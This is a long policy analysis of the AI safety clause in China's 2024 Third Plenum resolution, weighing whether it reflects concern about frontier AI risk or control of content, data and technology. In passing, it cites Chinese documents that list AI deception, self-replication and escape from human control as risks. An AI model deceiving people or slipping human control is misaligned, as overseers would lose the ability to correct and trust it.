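In the answer, the compilers call for stronger supervision, strategic research, prevention and prompt handling of loopholes, but they do not say who should do any of it. They mention no agency or law, and propose no testing requirement or threshold for which systems the rules would cover.

Other answers to "why" questions in the same book are far more practical than the one on AI safety, so the form of the question doesn't seem to explain the difference. The answer on social credit (China's system of records on whether companies and people keep their obligations) ends with five steps, the first of which is legislation. The answer on organising major scientific projects covers milestones, funding and outside supervision. The one on climate adaptation includes a count of the provinces and cities that had already acted, followed by a programme of work. The answer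 on AI safety has nothing comparable, most likely because nothing had been decided. If there had been a plan to build a specific regulator, the official account of why China needed one would probably have mentioned it.

### The line about "uninhibited growth"

The guide's most quoted words reached English readers through The Economist, which reported that the guide urged China to "abandon uninhibited growth that comes at the cost of sacrificing safety". The line is about AI. In the Chinese text, it appears in the second reason given under question 97, between a warning about the unforeseeable risks of AI and a call to strengthen its supervision. Some readers doubted this because the line sounds like Xi's usual language on the economy, where he has long asked officials to give security more weight alongside growth.

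The doubters had a point about the vocabulary, however. The Chinese word translated as "uninhibited" is 粗放 (*cufang*), an economics term for "extensive" growth, which comes from adding labour, capital and materials rather than using them better. The word also has overtones of carelessness. The answer to question 17, on new technology and productivity, describes a shift from piling up inputs to combining them well. CSIS's translators accordingly use "extensive growth" in the AI passage too. "Crude growth" would be a reasonable compromise.

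"Uninhibited growth" suggests an AI industry expanding without restraint, which would need to slow down, while "crude growth" suggests wasteful and careless expansion, which would need to become more careful. The compilers' remedy, developing and governing together, fits the second reading. They don't call for fewer or weaker AI systems in the passage, and the whole paragraph is an argument about how AI can best serve economic development.

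The magazine's other borrowings also become milder in their original places.

| The Economist | Chinese text | CSIS | Place in the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| "abandon uninhibited growth" | 摒弃……粗放增长 | "abandon the pursuit of extensive growth" | second reason, on development |
| AI will determine "the fate of all mankind" | 人工智能攸关全人类命运 | "AI is tied to the destiny of all mankind" | third reason, on global governance |
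| AI must always be controllable | 确保人工智能安全、可靠、可控 | "safe, reliable, and controllable" | introduction and second reason |
| regulation should be pre-emptive | 前瞻预防与约束引导 | "forward-looking prevention and constraint" | first and second reasons |

The second and third rows matter most. The Economist connects them with "since", so that AI must always be controllable because it will determine the fate of mankind. The guide puts the two ideas in different paragraphs and does not connect them this way. The sentence about mankind is in the third reason, where it explains why all countries pay attention to supervising AI. The demand for control is the standard formula about safe, reliable and controllable AI. The verb 攸关 is also weaker than "determine" and means to vitally concern or affect something. It is still strong, and compilers who thought of AI as just another consumer product would not have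 used it. But the sentence appears in a diplomatic paragraph, and Chinese officials often speak of mankind's shared destiny in diplomatic texts on subjects from trade to climate.

The guide supports the fourth row well. It mentions forward-looking prevention twice, and the compilers explicitly reject governing after the event. The sharper contrast between pre-emptive and passive responses is in question 95, but there it applies to warning systems for national security risks in general.

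### Zhuang Rongwen's interview

In August, Zhuang discussed what the resolution meant for the governance of cyberspace. According to AI Safety in China, he set out three aims for AI: strengthening China's own large models and computing power, guiding the use of AI in different industries, and holding a "bottom line" on *anquan*. For the last aim, he proposed standards for safety testing and emergency response, along with efforts to prevent misuse such as leaks of personal information, fake information and violations of intellectual property.

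All three examples were already subjects of the chatbot rules that the CAC issued in 2023. Nothing in this list suggests that the CAC understood the plenum as a mandate to deal with frontier AI, and the order of the aims, with development first, is also familiar. However, Zhuang was using the interview to explain the resolution's plans for cyberspace, which include the separate line on generative AI, and he had no particular reason to describe the safety clause. He may have been talking only about his agency's existing job.

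The mention of "emergency response" is more interesting than that of testing standards, some of which TC260 had already written. Emergency plans belong with the floods, epidemics and industrial accidents that fill article 51, and they make sense only if someone expects an AI failure that calls for a quick reaction. That failure might be a serious incident with a powerful model, or a faulty chatbot spreading rumours to millions of users, which the CAC would certainly regard as an emergency. Zhuang's wording, as reported, fits both. Even so, emergency plans are a concrete instrument, which is more than the study guide offers, and Zhuang was in a position to order the work.

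### The *People's Daily* article

Of the four, only the *People's Daily* article uses wording like that of AI safety researchers. Sheehan reports that it stressed the potential safety risks of large models and called for research into "frontier safety technology" and for advanced techniques to ensure the "safety and controllability of general-purpose large models" (his translation). He reads this as a more explicit reference to the risks that Western researchers discuss.

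The study guide deals mostly with AI's effects on society, in the areas of jobs, ethics, privacy and relations between states. A government could respond to these with retraining schemes, privacy law and diplomacy, without studying how the models work. The newspaper's phrases refer to problems with the models themselves, which call for technical research. These phrases also come from the field's current vocabulary, whereas the guide's list had been in circulation for seven years. The two texts are compatible, since an official could believe both that AI disrupts employment and that large models need better safety techniques. The guide's passage on unforeseeable risks leaves room for the second belief.

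"Frontier safety technology" may just mean the latest safety technology for AI of any kind, with no allusion to "frontier AI" in the Western sense. The Chinese word behind "frontier" is presumably 前沿 (*qianyan*), which CSIS's translators render as "cutting-edge" throughout the study guide. "Controllability" is also ambiguous, but less so here than in the leaders' slogans. Here the word is applied to general-purpose models, with a call for techniques to achieve it, so it more naturally means control over the models' behaviour.

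The larger uncertainty is how much authority the article carries. Sheehan calls it an op-ed, does not name the author, and dates it only to the weeks after the resolution, which puts it between 21 July and 27 August, when his own analysis came out. If a minister or a senior Party official wrote it, the phrases would be strong evidence that people responsible for carrying out the clause had advanced models in mind. If the author was one of the scientists who had been arguing for AI safety since 2023, the interpretation would be the scientist's own. Publication would still show that the Party's main newspaper was willing to print the scientists' case as a commentary on the plenum, and editors there choose carefully what they publish about a Central Committee decision.

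## Does the clause show that Party leaders worry about frontier AI risk?

The people who read the clause as a sign of concern about frontier AI risk were mostly specialists in Chinese AI policy. As early as 26 July 2024, five days after state media published the resolution, the weekly newsletter Transformer quoted Matt Sheehan calling the clause "the clearest indication we've seen" that concerns about AI safety had reached the top of the Party. He added that the leaders intended to take some action.

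A month later, after reading the explanatory materials, Sheehan was more careful and described a "mixed picture" in his Carnegie analysis. He still concluded that the leadership sees AI safety in the context of large-scale threats to the public and plans to do something about them. He left open which risks the leadership had in mind and what regulators would do. He would judge by what the government did next, above all whether it created or strengthened institutions that test frontier models.

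In September Sheehan sounded surer again. In *How China Thinks About AI Safety*, an interview for the China Media Project (Colville 2024), he said that no Party document of this rank had previously referred to AI safety in the sense of public safety rather than content. He also said that "AI safety" in Chinese policy documents refers specifically to AI escaping human control or to very large catastrophes, and so leaves out deepfakes. That reading goes beyond anything in the official texts of 2024. The AI Safety Governance Framework, which TC260 published that month, puts loss of control at the end of a long list that includes hallucination, leaked state secrets and undetected deepfakes, as the China Media Project noted. Sheehan's August verdict is the best supported of the three.

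In a talk in late 2024, Ng, of Concordia AI, called the clause "one of the strongest public signals" that the top of the Chinese system is concerned about AI safety, and added that its implementation remained to be seen. She was comparing it with earlier signals, which were weak. In 2025 Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #20* put the clause among the "more vague" official statements, because by then a Politburo session had produced something more specific.

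The Economist makes the strongest claim. It divides the Chinese elite into "doomers", led by scientists such as Andrew Yao, and "accelerationists", who want faster progress, and argues that the outcome depends on Xi. It calls the plenum "his clearest signal yet" that he takes the doomers' concerns seriously, and says the clause refers to AI's potential to endanger humans. It presents this reading as fact, although the word *anquan* is too ambiguous to establish that.

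The three sentences are worded similarly, but The Economist's makes a stronger claim. It is true only if Xi takes seriously the fear that AI could threaten the human race. Ng's sentence, and Sheehan's from July, would be true even if the leaders worried only about driverless cars and faulty medical software, which are also AI safety issues.

### The argument, premise by premise

None of the three sets out the whole argument, but pieced together it runs like this:

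1. A plenum resolution reflects what the top leadership thinks.
2. The AI safety clause is new.
3. The drafters put it among hazards that can hurt large numbers of people.
4. Scientists who warn of an AI catastrophe have access to the leaders.
5. So the leaders share some of the scientists' worry.

Few specialists would dispute the first premise. Ng counts plenum documents among the most authoritative signs of leadership thinking. *Steady as Xi goes?*, an August 2024 commentary from the University of Technology Sydney, also treats them as authoritative, though it found little new in this one. But the premise shows only that the leaders approved the clause, not that they cared about it. The Economist reports a turf war among regulators, in which the industry ministry told researchers to test models for threats to humans while the science ministry and the economic planners favoured faster development.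 The clause could be there because one ministry got it past the others. In his account of the drafting, Xi doesn't identify who proposed it.

The second premise is half true. A Party meeting in May 2023 had already called for officials to assess AI's potential risks, take precautions and ensure that AI is safe, reliable and controllable, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *AI in China*. Xi had used nearly the same sentence at the Politburo's session on AI in 2018. The plenum added the instruction to build a supervision system, but the China Media Project traces even this to the Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023. That origin slightly supports the frontier-risk reading, because Xi also endorsed human control of AI in the Initiative. This was also the first Third Plenum since the release of ChatGPT, so almost anything the Committee said there about supervising such systems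 would have been new for a Third Plenum.

The third premise is the best supported. The resolution's layout suggests that the clause is about dangers to the public rather than chatbot answers, but it doesn't show how large those dangers are.

### Do the worried scientists have the leaders' ear?

The argument depends mostly on the fourth premise, because the clause itself doesn't mention catastrophe. Without the scientists, there would be no particular reason to think the leaders had catastrophic risks in mind.

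Yao is the usual example. Xi sent him a letter in June 2024, a month before the plenum. The Economist describes the letter as praise for his work on AI and presents the plenum as Xi's next step. Sheehan described it to Colville as congratulations on 20 years of work in China. Neither reports that it mentioned safety, and Xi could have sent such congratulations to an eminent scientist with any opinion on AI risk. In July 2024 Yao said that AI poses a greater existential risk than nuclear or biological weapons, but Sheehan had not seen his name among the speakers at the Politburo's study sessions, where outside experts lecture the leaders.

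These sessions are the best-documented channel. In DigiChina's *Forum* on Xi's message to the Politburo, Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, calls them important opportunities for experts to inform senior leaders. But Gao Wen's session on AI took place in 2018, three years before he co-wrote the paper on catastrophic AGI that shows his concern.

Xue Lan, who co-wrote the 2023 paper with Yao, Hinton and Bengio, has lectured at study sessions three times, according to ChinaTalk. His most recent lecture, in 2019, was on emergency management, which is also largely what Article 51 is about. Xue worries about AI too, so he may have helped get the clause included, but this is a guess, and he gave that lecture three years before ChatGPT was released.

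Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes Yao, Xue and Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, as well-connected "policy entrepreneurs" who had long warned of catastrophic AI risks, and discusses the obstacles to their influence. In June 2025, almost a year after the plenum, its analysts were still waiting to see at that summer's World AI Conference how seriously top leaders engaged with frontier AI safety.

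The most direct contact came from Henry Kissinger, the former US secretary of state. On his last visit to Beijing, in July 2023, he warned Xi in person about the catastrophic risks of AI, according to The Economist. American technology executives and former officials have since continued these discussions with Chinese counterparts.

People who put AI development first also have access to the leadership. Zhu Songchun, a Party adviser who runs a state-backed programme to develop AGI, has compared the importance of AI with that of "Two Bombs, One Satellite", the Mao-era project to build long-range nuclear weapons. Yin Hejun, the science minister, wrote in 2024 that development, including in AI, was China's greatest source of security. As a minister, he is closer to the leadership than any professor. So the fourth premise explains how the leaders could have come to worry about catastrophe, but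 they could have picked up the opposite view in the same way. When Colville asked what senior leaders understand about AI, Sheehan answered "we don't really know". He called the evidence for Yao's influence circumstantial.

With these corrections the premises are still mostly true, but the conclusion follows only weakly. The leadership would probably have adopted the clause even if none of its members had thought about runaway AI. By mid-2024 the European Union had passed its AI Act, Britain and the United States had founded safety institutes, and the study guide presented supervision as something all countries now took seriously. A worried leadership would also have adopted the clause, and would have been somewhat more inclined to place it among the mass hazards. The clause is therefore modest evidence for the frontier-risk reading.

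### Objections and replies

**The study guide's answer on the clause doesn't mention catastrophic risk.** Sheehan relied heavily on this omission in his August verdict. Two facts weaken it as evidence against the frontier-risk reading. The compilers took their list of risks from a 2017 plan, and the *People's Daily* article came closer to frontier risk. The omission still counts against that reading, because an official explanation that mentioned loss of control would have been the best evidence available for it, and no such explanation exists.

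**The Party uses safety phrases routinely.** Its leaders had been saying "safe, reliable and controllable" for years, and outsiders can learn little about their concerns from a phrase they repeat so often. Those who think the clause does show worry reply that it differs from these phrases because it orders the creation of a supervision system, in a document that officials must carry out by 2029.

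A stronger objection is that Party documents have to cover everything, so the clause may be there mainly so that the leadership can later point to it. In that case, it would have few consequences. The early evidence is inconclusive. According to AI Safety in China, Shanghai and Beijing both founded institutes for AI safety and governance in 2024. The Shanghai institute dates from 8 July, before the plenum met, so it can't be a response to the clause. The Beijing institute followed on 3 September, which would be very quick for an institution created in response to one line in a resolution.

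**The signal may be meant for foreign audiences.** Much of the evidence on Chinese views of frontier risk comes from diplomacy: the Bletchley Declaration, the Global AI Governance Initiative and the Geneva talks. *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) collects such statements for MIRI, an American institute that campaigns against building superintelligence. The starkest Chinese warning about loss of control that the collection includes from 2023 comes from a speech at the United Nations. China's wish to help write global rules could account for much of this language.

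The objection that the leadership included the clause to impress foreigners with its concern is rather weak. The Committee addressed the resolution to Party committees and ministries. The communiqué, which foreign reporters saw first, would have been a better place for such a message, but the Committee left AI out of it.

The objection weakens the other evidence more. In 2023 and 2024, officials talked about human control mainly abroad, while at home they talked mostly about jobs, privacy and false information. Exceptions include the 2021 ethical norms and a February 2024 technical document in which, Ng reports, TC260 asked providers of generative AI to watch for long-term risks such as deception, self-replication, and misuse for cyberattacks or for biological and chemical weapons. Both documents come from expert committees rather than from leaders.

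**Leaders fear falling behind the United States at least as much.** Sheehan himself writes that China's leaders are "just as, if not more" worried about the American lead, and that policy advisers often cite an old Party saying that failing to develop is the greatest threat to security. The Economist attributes the same view to most of China's security officials. Sheehan replies that a government can hold both fears, and he expects work on safety to increase alongside the effort to catch up. That seems right as an answer to anyone who thinks a country in a race can't worry about safety, but he concedes that the leaders may put the race first.

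### A Party School paper on an AI "Chernobyl"

If the clause had been a mandate to prevent AI catastrophe, Chinese writers who fear one should have cited it. One such writer is Weng Chunlu, a doctoral student in politics and law at the Central Party School. Weng's paper *From second-order prevention to fourth-order avoidance*, published in *China Soft Science* in June 2025, discusses how to avoid an AI accident comparable to Chernobyl. Weng (2025) criticizes earlier research for treating AI as an ordinary social problem and neglecting extreme risks.

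The title refers to stages of a risk. Ordinary risk management covers two, the process by which a danger develops and the outcome. Weng adds an earlier stage, the agent that causes the danger, because AI systems are opaque and act too fast for people to intervene. Another stage comes after the outcome, when the harm passes to later generations. Weng also sorts AI dangers into black swans and gray rhinos, terms Xi used in his speech to the plenum, but not about AI.

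The worst case in the paper is an AI that breaks free of human control and brings down values, technology and social order together. Weng wants planners to treat such a scenario as certain to happen rather than as a remote possibility, and proposes severe measures:

- a physical cut-off for critical systems, independent of their software, like a circuit breaker
- monthly audits for any model that can write code on its own
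- deposits from the makers of robots, in proportion to the most damage a robot could do
- a worldwide freeze on parts of similar systems when one of them shows an extreme risk
- lifelong liability for developers

Weng even suggests that some people should live entirely apart from AI so that no system could learn how they think, an idea from Liu Cixin's *Three-Body* novels that Weng admits sounds like science fiction. Much of the rest deals with more ordinary concerns like medical errors, electricity use and lost jobs.

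Weng cites Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, probably the best-known book on runaway AI, and a 2016 paper on AI accidents whose first author was Dario Amodei, later the head of Anthropic. The paper never mentions the plenum or the AI safety clause, and none of its 32 references is to the resolution. This is surprising because the paper came from a state-funded project on national security law, and Chinese scholars usually cite a recent Party decision when it supports their proposals. Weng was one student, and the omission may mean nothing. The paper shows that someone at the Party School could write about AI catastrophe in an official journal without citing the clause, but it isn't evidence that people inside the Party system understood the clause as being about catastrophe.

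Scholars who did write about the clause had a different emphasis. Zhang and Li's *Establishing an Artificial Intelligence Security Regulator System in China* (2025) opened a journal's series on the plenum. Both work at the Institute of Industrial Economics of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, the main state research body in the field. They call the new system a necessary response to AI risks, but also a first step towards removing institutional constraints and releasing new sources of growth. They want "responsible" regulation that helps society develop, led by government and supported by markets and communities. Their position is close to the study guide's.

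### Have they heard of it, do they rank it high, and will they restrict AI because of it?

There is good evidence from 2024 that China's leaders have heard of frontier AI risk, weak evidence that they rank it high among their concerns, and almost none that they will hold back AI development because of it. People who argue about the clause often conflate these three claims.

Party leaders had almost certainly heard of frontier AI risk, though the clause is not the main evidence for this. Kissinger told Xi about it, the government signed the Bletchley Declaration, and Xinhua wrote about it during the plenum itself. It is less clear how well they understood it. In DigiChina's *Forum* on the 2026 World AI Conference, Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies identifies Xi's speech there, two years after the plenum, as his first known mention of loss of control as a danger specific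 to AI.

One clause among 300 reforms is far from enough to support the second claim. In the same forum, Xiaomeng Lu of the Eurasia Group, a political risk consultancy, recalls that while Chinese models lagged behind American ones, decision makers treated the safety of foundation models (the large general-purpose systems on which others are built) as a distant, low-priority concern. Chinese models did lag in 2024. This also fits Ng's account of TC260. When the committee began turning its February document into a national standard, the first draft, in May, no longer specified the long-term risks that the document had listed. So two months before the plenum, the body that writes the detailed rules did not think the standard had to include these risks. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* reports that even later, a state-affiliated think tank acknowledged the risk of losing control of AI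 but gave it medium-to-low priority.

None of this proves that Xi ranked frontier risk low. Officials can lag behind their leaders, who may have meant the clause to make them catch up. But the only evidence that he ranked it high in 2024 is the clause, the letter to Yao and a few words in a book that he may not have edited.

The third claim appears in The Economist, which suggested that the resolution might lead to new restrictions on AI research, and that China would then have gone further than any other big country. But the magazine also reported evidence against this, saying that disagreement between ministries had pushed a national AI law off the government's agenda. That is slightly overstated, since Geopolitechs (2024), a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, found the draft law still listed in the State Council's May 2024 plan as a project in preparation, but the law was not advancing.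 On 11 July, a week before the plenum adopted the resolution, Wang Hongyu, an official of the legislature's legal commission, gave a speech on the law and, according to The Economist, warned against putting either safety or expediency first.

Singer and Sheehan argue that Chinese leaders tighten control over AI when China seems to be doing well and loosen it to promote growth when China seems to be falling behind. In the summer of 2024 the leaders felt behind, so this pattern would predict the least appetite for restrictions at that time.

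Supervision doesn't have to mean restriction, however. Ng points out that if regulators came to worry about frontier risks, they could add questions to the safety assessments that developers already have to complete, such as whether a model helps someone make a biological weapon. That would bring frontier risk into Chinese regulation without slowing developers down much. Sheehan told The Economist that China would probably create an AI safety institute like the British and American ones, though in his own article he stressed the bureaucratic hurdles. Those two institutes test frontier models, but neither had the power to stop a company from building one.

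## Does the clause instead mean control of content, data and technology?

When the Central Committee adopted the clause, Chinese officials already supervised AI, mostly the content of chatbots' answers. According to the control reading, officials who promise to supervise the *anquan* of AI therefore mean to continue this work, and the word is broad enough to cover it. The reading has three forms, which differ in whether the state wants to control the content that AI systems produce, the data and networks around them, or the technology itself.

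Few of the analysts who describe Chinese AI policy as control of content, data and technology were writing about the clause in article 51. Some discuss the resolution's line on generative AI in article 40, and others discuss the word *anquan* or China's AI strategy in general. The control reading of article 51 is therefore mostly an inference from work on related subjects. It may still be right, because officials will carry out the clause with their existing staff and habits.

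### Content

In its client note, Hutong Research attributes the focus on content to path dependence. China already had a sophisticated and effective system for policing the internet when generative AI arrived, so policymakers treated AI as another part of cyberspace. Hutong traces this view to the Party's 2020 guidelines on building a law-based society. It also suggests that officials can easily picture the damage from an unpredictable chatbot because the Party has long experience of managing public discourse. Hutong doesn't say so, but by the same logic they would find runaway AI harder to picture.

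Kevin Xu, who writes the newsletter Interconnected, came to a similar view in the week after the resolution's release. Xu found the term "generative artificial intelligence" only once in the resolution's roughly 22,000 characters, in the part on culture, and concluded that the government sees the technology as a threat to manage. A language model's answers are probabilistic, so nobody can test in advance everything it might tell a user, which is awkward for a government that wants complete control of public discourse. Xu did not expect regulators to crush the industry as they had online tutoring in 2021, and called their stance "wait and see". He also said the resolution's other mentions of AI were about technological progress, which overlooks the safety clause.

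Both are good accounts of article 40. Extending them to article 51 requires assuming that Chinese officials mean the same thing by AI *anquan* wherever they use it. The European Values Center, a Czech think tank, comes close to asserting this in *China Cyberspace Powered by AI*, a commentary on a November 2025 Politburo session about the internet. It writes that "AI safety" in China refers to regime security, political stability and core socialist values, not the protection of users. The claim about users is wrong. The study guide's answer on the clause lists privacy and jobs among the risks. In DigiChina's *Xi's Message to the Politburo on AI*, Gabriel Wagner and Jason Zhou of Concordia AI describe the existing regulations as mainly about political content, privacy and bias, and the rules on privacy and bias protect users.

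The best evidence that the clause means control of content is the CAC's procedure for approving chatbots, which Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* (2025) describes. A developer who wants to offer a chatbot or image generator to the public must first assess it against a bank of questions based on the risks in TC260's technical document, such as violations of core socialist values, discrimination and commercial wrongdoing. The developer then gives regulators access to the model before release, and both the provincial and the national cyberspace offices must approve it. Concordia AI compares the process to licensing. By the end of 2024, 302 systems had gone through it, 238 of them in that year. If the CAC runs the new safety system, its staff will very likely start from this procedure.

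### Data and cybersecurity

The clause shares its sentence with cybersecurity, and Wang Jingtao, a deputy director of the CAC, has read the sentence as a single item. In *Accelerating the Modernization of the National Cybersecurity System and Capabilities* (2025), an article for the magazine *New Security*, he quoted the whole sentence alongside the resolution's lines on data security and cross-border data flows, and called them all new strategic tasks "in the field of cybersecurity". No other official text ties the clause so firmly to one of the control reading's three subjects.

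Wang's grouping does not follow the resolution, though. He presents the lines on data as part of the plenum's arrangements for national security, but they come from article 9, on the digital economy. He sorted the reforms by what his agency does rather than by where the drafters put them. The CAC evidently does not treat the resolution's layout as binding, so the layout is a weaker guide to how officials will use the clause. But an agency with something to gain would be expected to group the reforms this way. As Sheehan points out, several parts of the Chinese state were competing to lead on AI governance, and an official who puts AI safety under cybersecurity is also claiming it for the CAC.

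Wang also uses the term "cybersecurity" broadly. He warns that an attack could paralyse critical infrastructure, with "catastrophic consequences", and he wants officials to guard against risks to political and ideological security online. His usage makes content control part of cybersecurity, which supports the control reading, but it also includes disasters on the scale of those in article 51. An AI system that helped someone bring down a power grid would be a frontier risk and would fall within Wang's subject.

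The legislature later took a similar route. According to China Daily's *Nation to update cyber law to strengthen AI oversight* (2025), a spokesman for the legislature's Legislative Affairs Commission announced that China would amend the 2017 Cybersecurity Law to strengthen regulation of AI security risks. This choice fits the cybersecurity form of the reading, but convenience could also explain it. The general AI law had stalled, and Concordia AI reports that as early as July 2024 a legislative official had signalled a preference for applying existing rules flexibly or passing minor legislation. The Cybersecurity Law was the obvious place to add AI provisions, whatever kind of risk the legislators had in mind.

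### Sovereign control

*Anquan* can also mean that China does not depend on anyone else. In answer 22, on supply chains, Interpret: China's *100 Questions for Study and Guidance on the Resolution* describes a secure supply chain as one that keeps working under "blockades and suppression", and says that its security depends on independent control of the key links. The official book that explains the AI safety clause thus also uses *anquan* in a sense unrelated to accidents. Translators have differed over the word too. DigiChina's editors rendered Xi's 2018 phrase about AI as "secure, reliable, and controllable", while Wagner and Zhou preferred "safe" for the same words in DigiChina's 2025 forum.

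Paul Triolo, in that forum, thinks Xi called for "independent and controllable" AI hardware and software in April 2025 because China's leaders probably see it as an existential threat to fall behind in AI while the United States tightens its restrictions on technology. Johnson (2025), writing for the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington think tank, argues that the Party-state pursues frontier breakthroughs to secure sovereign control of general intelligence, and treats the spread of AI through the economy as equally important. Johnson also describes an effort to bring AGI models under Party-state governance, including how developers align, deploy and export them.

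Sovereignty here can mean independence from foreign suppliers or command over China's own developers. A supervision system does very little for the first aim, because inspecting AI companies does not give China advanced chips. The leaders also have a separate phrase for that aim, 自主可控 ("independent and controllable"), which the drafters used for supply chains in article 12 but not in the AI clause. The clause instead uses the regulator's word, *jianguan*, which fits the second aim exactly.

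There are signs of such control. Singer and Sheehan describe reports from early 2025 that Zhejiang provincial authorities were screening investors in DeepSeek, whose model had just caught up with the leading American ones, and that some of its staff had surrendered their passports. These events are poor evidence about the clause because they followed DeepSeek's success, which nobody on the drafting group could have foreseen, and because the authorities acted without any new supervision system. Sovereign control is the best supported of the three forms as an account of Chinese AI strategy, but the least supported as a reading of this clause.

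### One word, one sentence, one agency

The three forms make a better case together than separately. The word *anquan* covers protection against banned answers, data leaks, hacked networks and dependence on American chips. The CAC is also responsible for the first three. Singer and Sheehan describe how it expanded after 2020 from managing internet content into cybersecurity, data governance and algorithms.

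China's leaders have trained the CAC to understand *anquan* in a political sense. Wang quotes Xi's 2014 statement that "without cybersecurity, there is no national security," which uses *anquan* twice in Chinese. He also quotes Xi's warning that the Party cannot rule long-term unless it gets past the hurdle of the internet. An official guided by those statements would not start supervising AI *anquan* by testing models with chemistry questions. Xinhua's *China sees dynamic generative AI services with 190 models in use* (2024) reports that when the CAC's director, Zhuang Rongwen, spoke about the plenum in August 2024, he said regulators had registered more than 190 generative AI models, with over 600 million registered users, and promised progress in "security control".

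This is strong evidence of what the CAC would do without further instructions, but much weaker evidence of what the Central Committee wanted. The Committee did not name the CAC, and it asked for a system that China did not yet have. The leaders' older usage of *anquan* is also weaker evidence than it seems, because in the same decades they used the word for food, mines and medicines without any political meaning. Xi and the drafters could have relied on the CAC's habits if they wanted more of its usual work, but they would have had to spell out anything different, and they did not do so in July 2024.

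### Does the clause belong with the line on generative AI?

The China Media Project published its account in September 2024, the same week TC260 released its AI Safety Governance Framework. Alex Colville, a researcher at the project, quotes the resolution's promise to improve the mechanisms for developing and managing generative AI, then presents the safety system as planned "in line with this goal". Colville draws this link, but the resolution puts the two lines in different parts, ten articles apart.

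If the safety system exists to manage generative AI, it covers chatbots and image generators, the CAC is the natural agency to run it, and TC260's framework is its first draft. Colville accepts that the framework is the first draft and describes its provisions as features of the system, including protections to stop harmful prompts from producing "illegal and harmful content". He also gives political content a prominent place, noting the framework's concern for "ideological security" and recalling that the project's staff got a model from the Chinese company iFLYTEK to hallucinate about the Tiananmen massacre.

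Even so, this reading is not only about content. Colville opens by noting that Politburo members and prominent scientists had acknowledged that AI could be disastrous for humanity. He also reports the framework's warning about loss of human control, though he gives it less weight than the more practical risks. Joining the two lines therefore settles which technology the system covers, but not which dangers.

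If one keeps them apart, the system can also cover AI that doesn't generate text or pictures, such as the software in driverless cars or hospital equipment. The CAC then has no automatic right to run the system, and TC260's framework is only one committee's contribution to it.

Treating the lines in articles 40 and 51 as separate also creates a problem for the frontier-risk reading. The models that worry safety researchers most are generative AI. If the drafters divided AI by technology, those models would belong in article 40, alongside news propaganda and online opinion, and article 51 would cover only robots and cars. The frontier-risk reading works only if the drafters divided AI by kind of harm, with a model's everyday output in article 40 and its capacity for mass harm in article 51.

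The resolution does something similar for factories. Article 48 covers their emissions and article 51 covers their accidents, and neither article makes the other pointless. So a division by harm is quite plausible, and it describes the resolution better than Colville's link does. It still leaves open how large the harms in article 51 have to be.

### Would a new system for content be redundant?

Sheehan excludes content because the resolution deals with it elsewhere. It would also have been odd to promise a new system for content, since by July 2024 it was the aspect of AI that Chinese regulators controlled most firmly.

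China's approval process for chatbots was already close to a licence. Singer and Sheehan take the rising number of approvals as a sign that China was increasingly confident of controlling what its models produce. They also suggest that officials may have come to see chatbots as less dangerous than social media. A chatbot's wrong answer about Taiwan reaches one reader, whereas a social media post can reach millions. If so, the leadership had little reason to build a second system for policing chatbots.

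But a new system could bring together China's many existing rules, which were not yet connected, rather than duplicate them. A few months before the plenum, Jia Kai (2024), a public policy scholar at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, wrote a brief about TC260's technical document for a research centre at Tsinghua University. Jia called it the first time that a national body had set substantive requirements for assessing the *anquan* of AI algorithms. The document was not binding, and it left basic questions unanswered. Jia asked what should follow when a model fails an item, how to judge whether a company's self-assessment was valid, and how assessments should connect with the algorithm registry and with rules that sort algorithms into risk levels.

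Legal scholars made the same complaint more generally. *Needs, Experiences, and Pathways for Building China's Artificial Intelligence Governance System*, an article in a journal of Beihang University, describes how reliance on policy documents and scattered provisions in laws for particular fields has left Chinese AI governance fragmented and slow to respond. The verb "establish" is consistent with fixing this, since the drafters also used it elsewhere for combining existing pieces. Much of the safety material in the five-year plan of 2026 also consolidates existing mechanisms such as algorithm registration and security assessments, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan*.

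The redundancy argument therefore refutes only the narrow claim that the Committee wanted a second set of content rules. The new system could easily include content. But this gives little support to the content reading, because the scattered rules also concerned training data, privacy, discrimination and the reliability of models, and a system that joined them all would no longer be mainly about content.

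The part of the argument that still holds is about the scope of the old rules. *Navigating China's regulatory approach to generative artificial intelligence and large language models* points out that the 2023 measures apply only to services for the public in China. They exclude research and development, as well as business and industrial uses that do not serve the public directly. Under those measures, a company could train a powerful model and use it in-house without registering it. This gap hardly matters for content control, because the public never sees the output, but it matters far more for a model that runs a chemical plant or could help its users build a weapon. If the new system covers areas that the old rules missed, it is unlikely to find political speech there.

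### A heading for ministries to fill in

The Committee may have deliberately kept the clause broad, without choosing among these dangers, so that ministries could decide what it covers. No analyst defends this middle view at length, but two accounts of the clause come close.

At the start of 2025, Concordia AI called the clause's implementation the central question for China's domestic AI governance in the coming year. Although it regards the clause as a strong signal about safety, it was certain that government bodies would implement it but uncertain about almost everything else, including whether they would revive the national AI law or change any institutions.

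Zhang and Li go further and propose that China build a "responsible", government-led supervision system in which agencies regulate AI jointly, with binding laws alongside non-binding policies, norms and technical standards.

This is a design for governing AI in general, and it would be the same whether the main danger were biased hiring software, a hacked power station or an AI system out of human control. The two researchers, from a leading state institute, end with a list of remaining tasks, and the first are to define the scope of supervision, its technical requirements and its bottom lines. They also call for a "1+N" system, which in Chinese policy usually means one overarching document and any number of specific ones beneath it. Since their article came out in January 2025, half a year after the resolution, it suggests that the clause itself had not defined the scope.

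The same article helps explain why leaders anxious to catch up with the United States would promise more supervision in the summer of 2024, which is a puzzle on every reading of the clause. Zhang and Li expect the new system to free growth, presumably because companies invest more readily once they know the rules and because a unified system costs them less than a fragmented one. Both are industrial economists, so one would expect them to stress growth, and they speak for no ministry. But if the leaders shared their view, they could adopt the clause without contradicting their aim of catching up.

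A broad heading also suits the way Chinese regulators work. The China Media Project describes a preference for "small incisions", narrow standards and guidelines that officials can revise as the technology changes, over a single comprehensive law like the European Union's. Ministries that disagree about AI can all accept a broad heading, and each can then issue its own narrow standards and guidelines.

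The weakest part of the middle view is its claim that the drafters left the clause open deliberately. The first half of the sentence, on cybersecurity, is just as vague, and so are many of the resolution's other promises. The drafters may have left the clause open because they had weighed several dangers and wanted to cover them all, because ministries could not agree, or because nobody had thought much about it. An official who has to carry out the clause faces the same task in each case. But the reason matters for judging what the leaders feared, because only the first explanation would mean that they had considered catastrophic risks.

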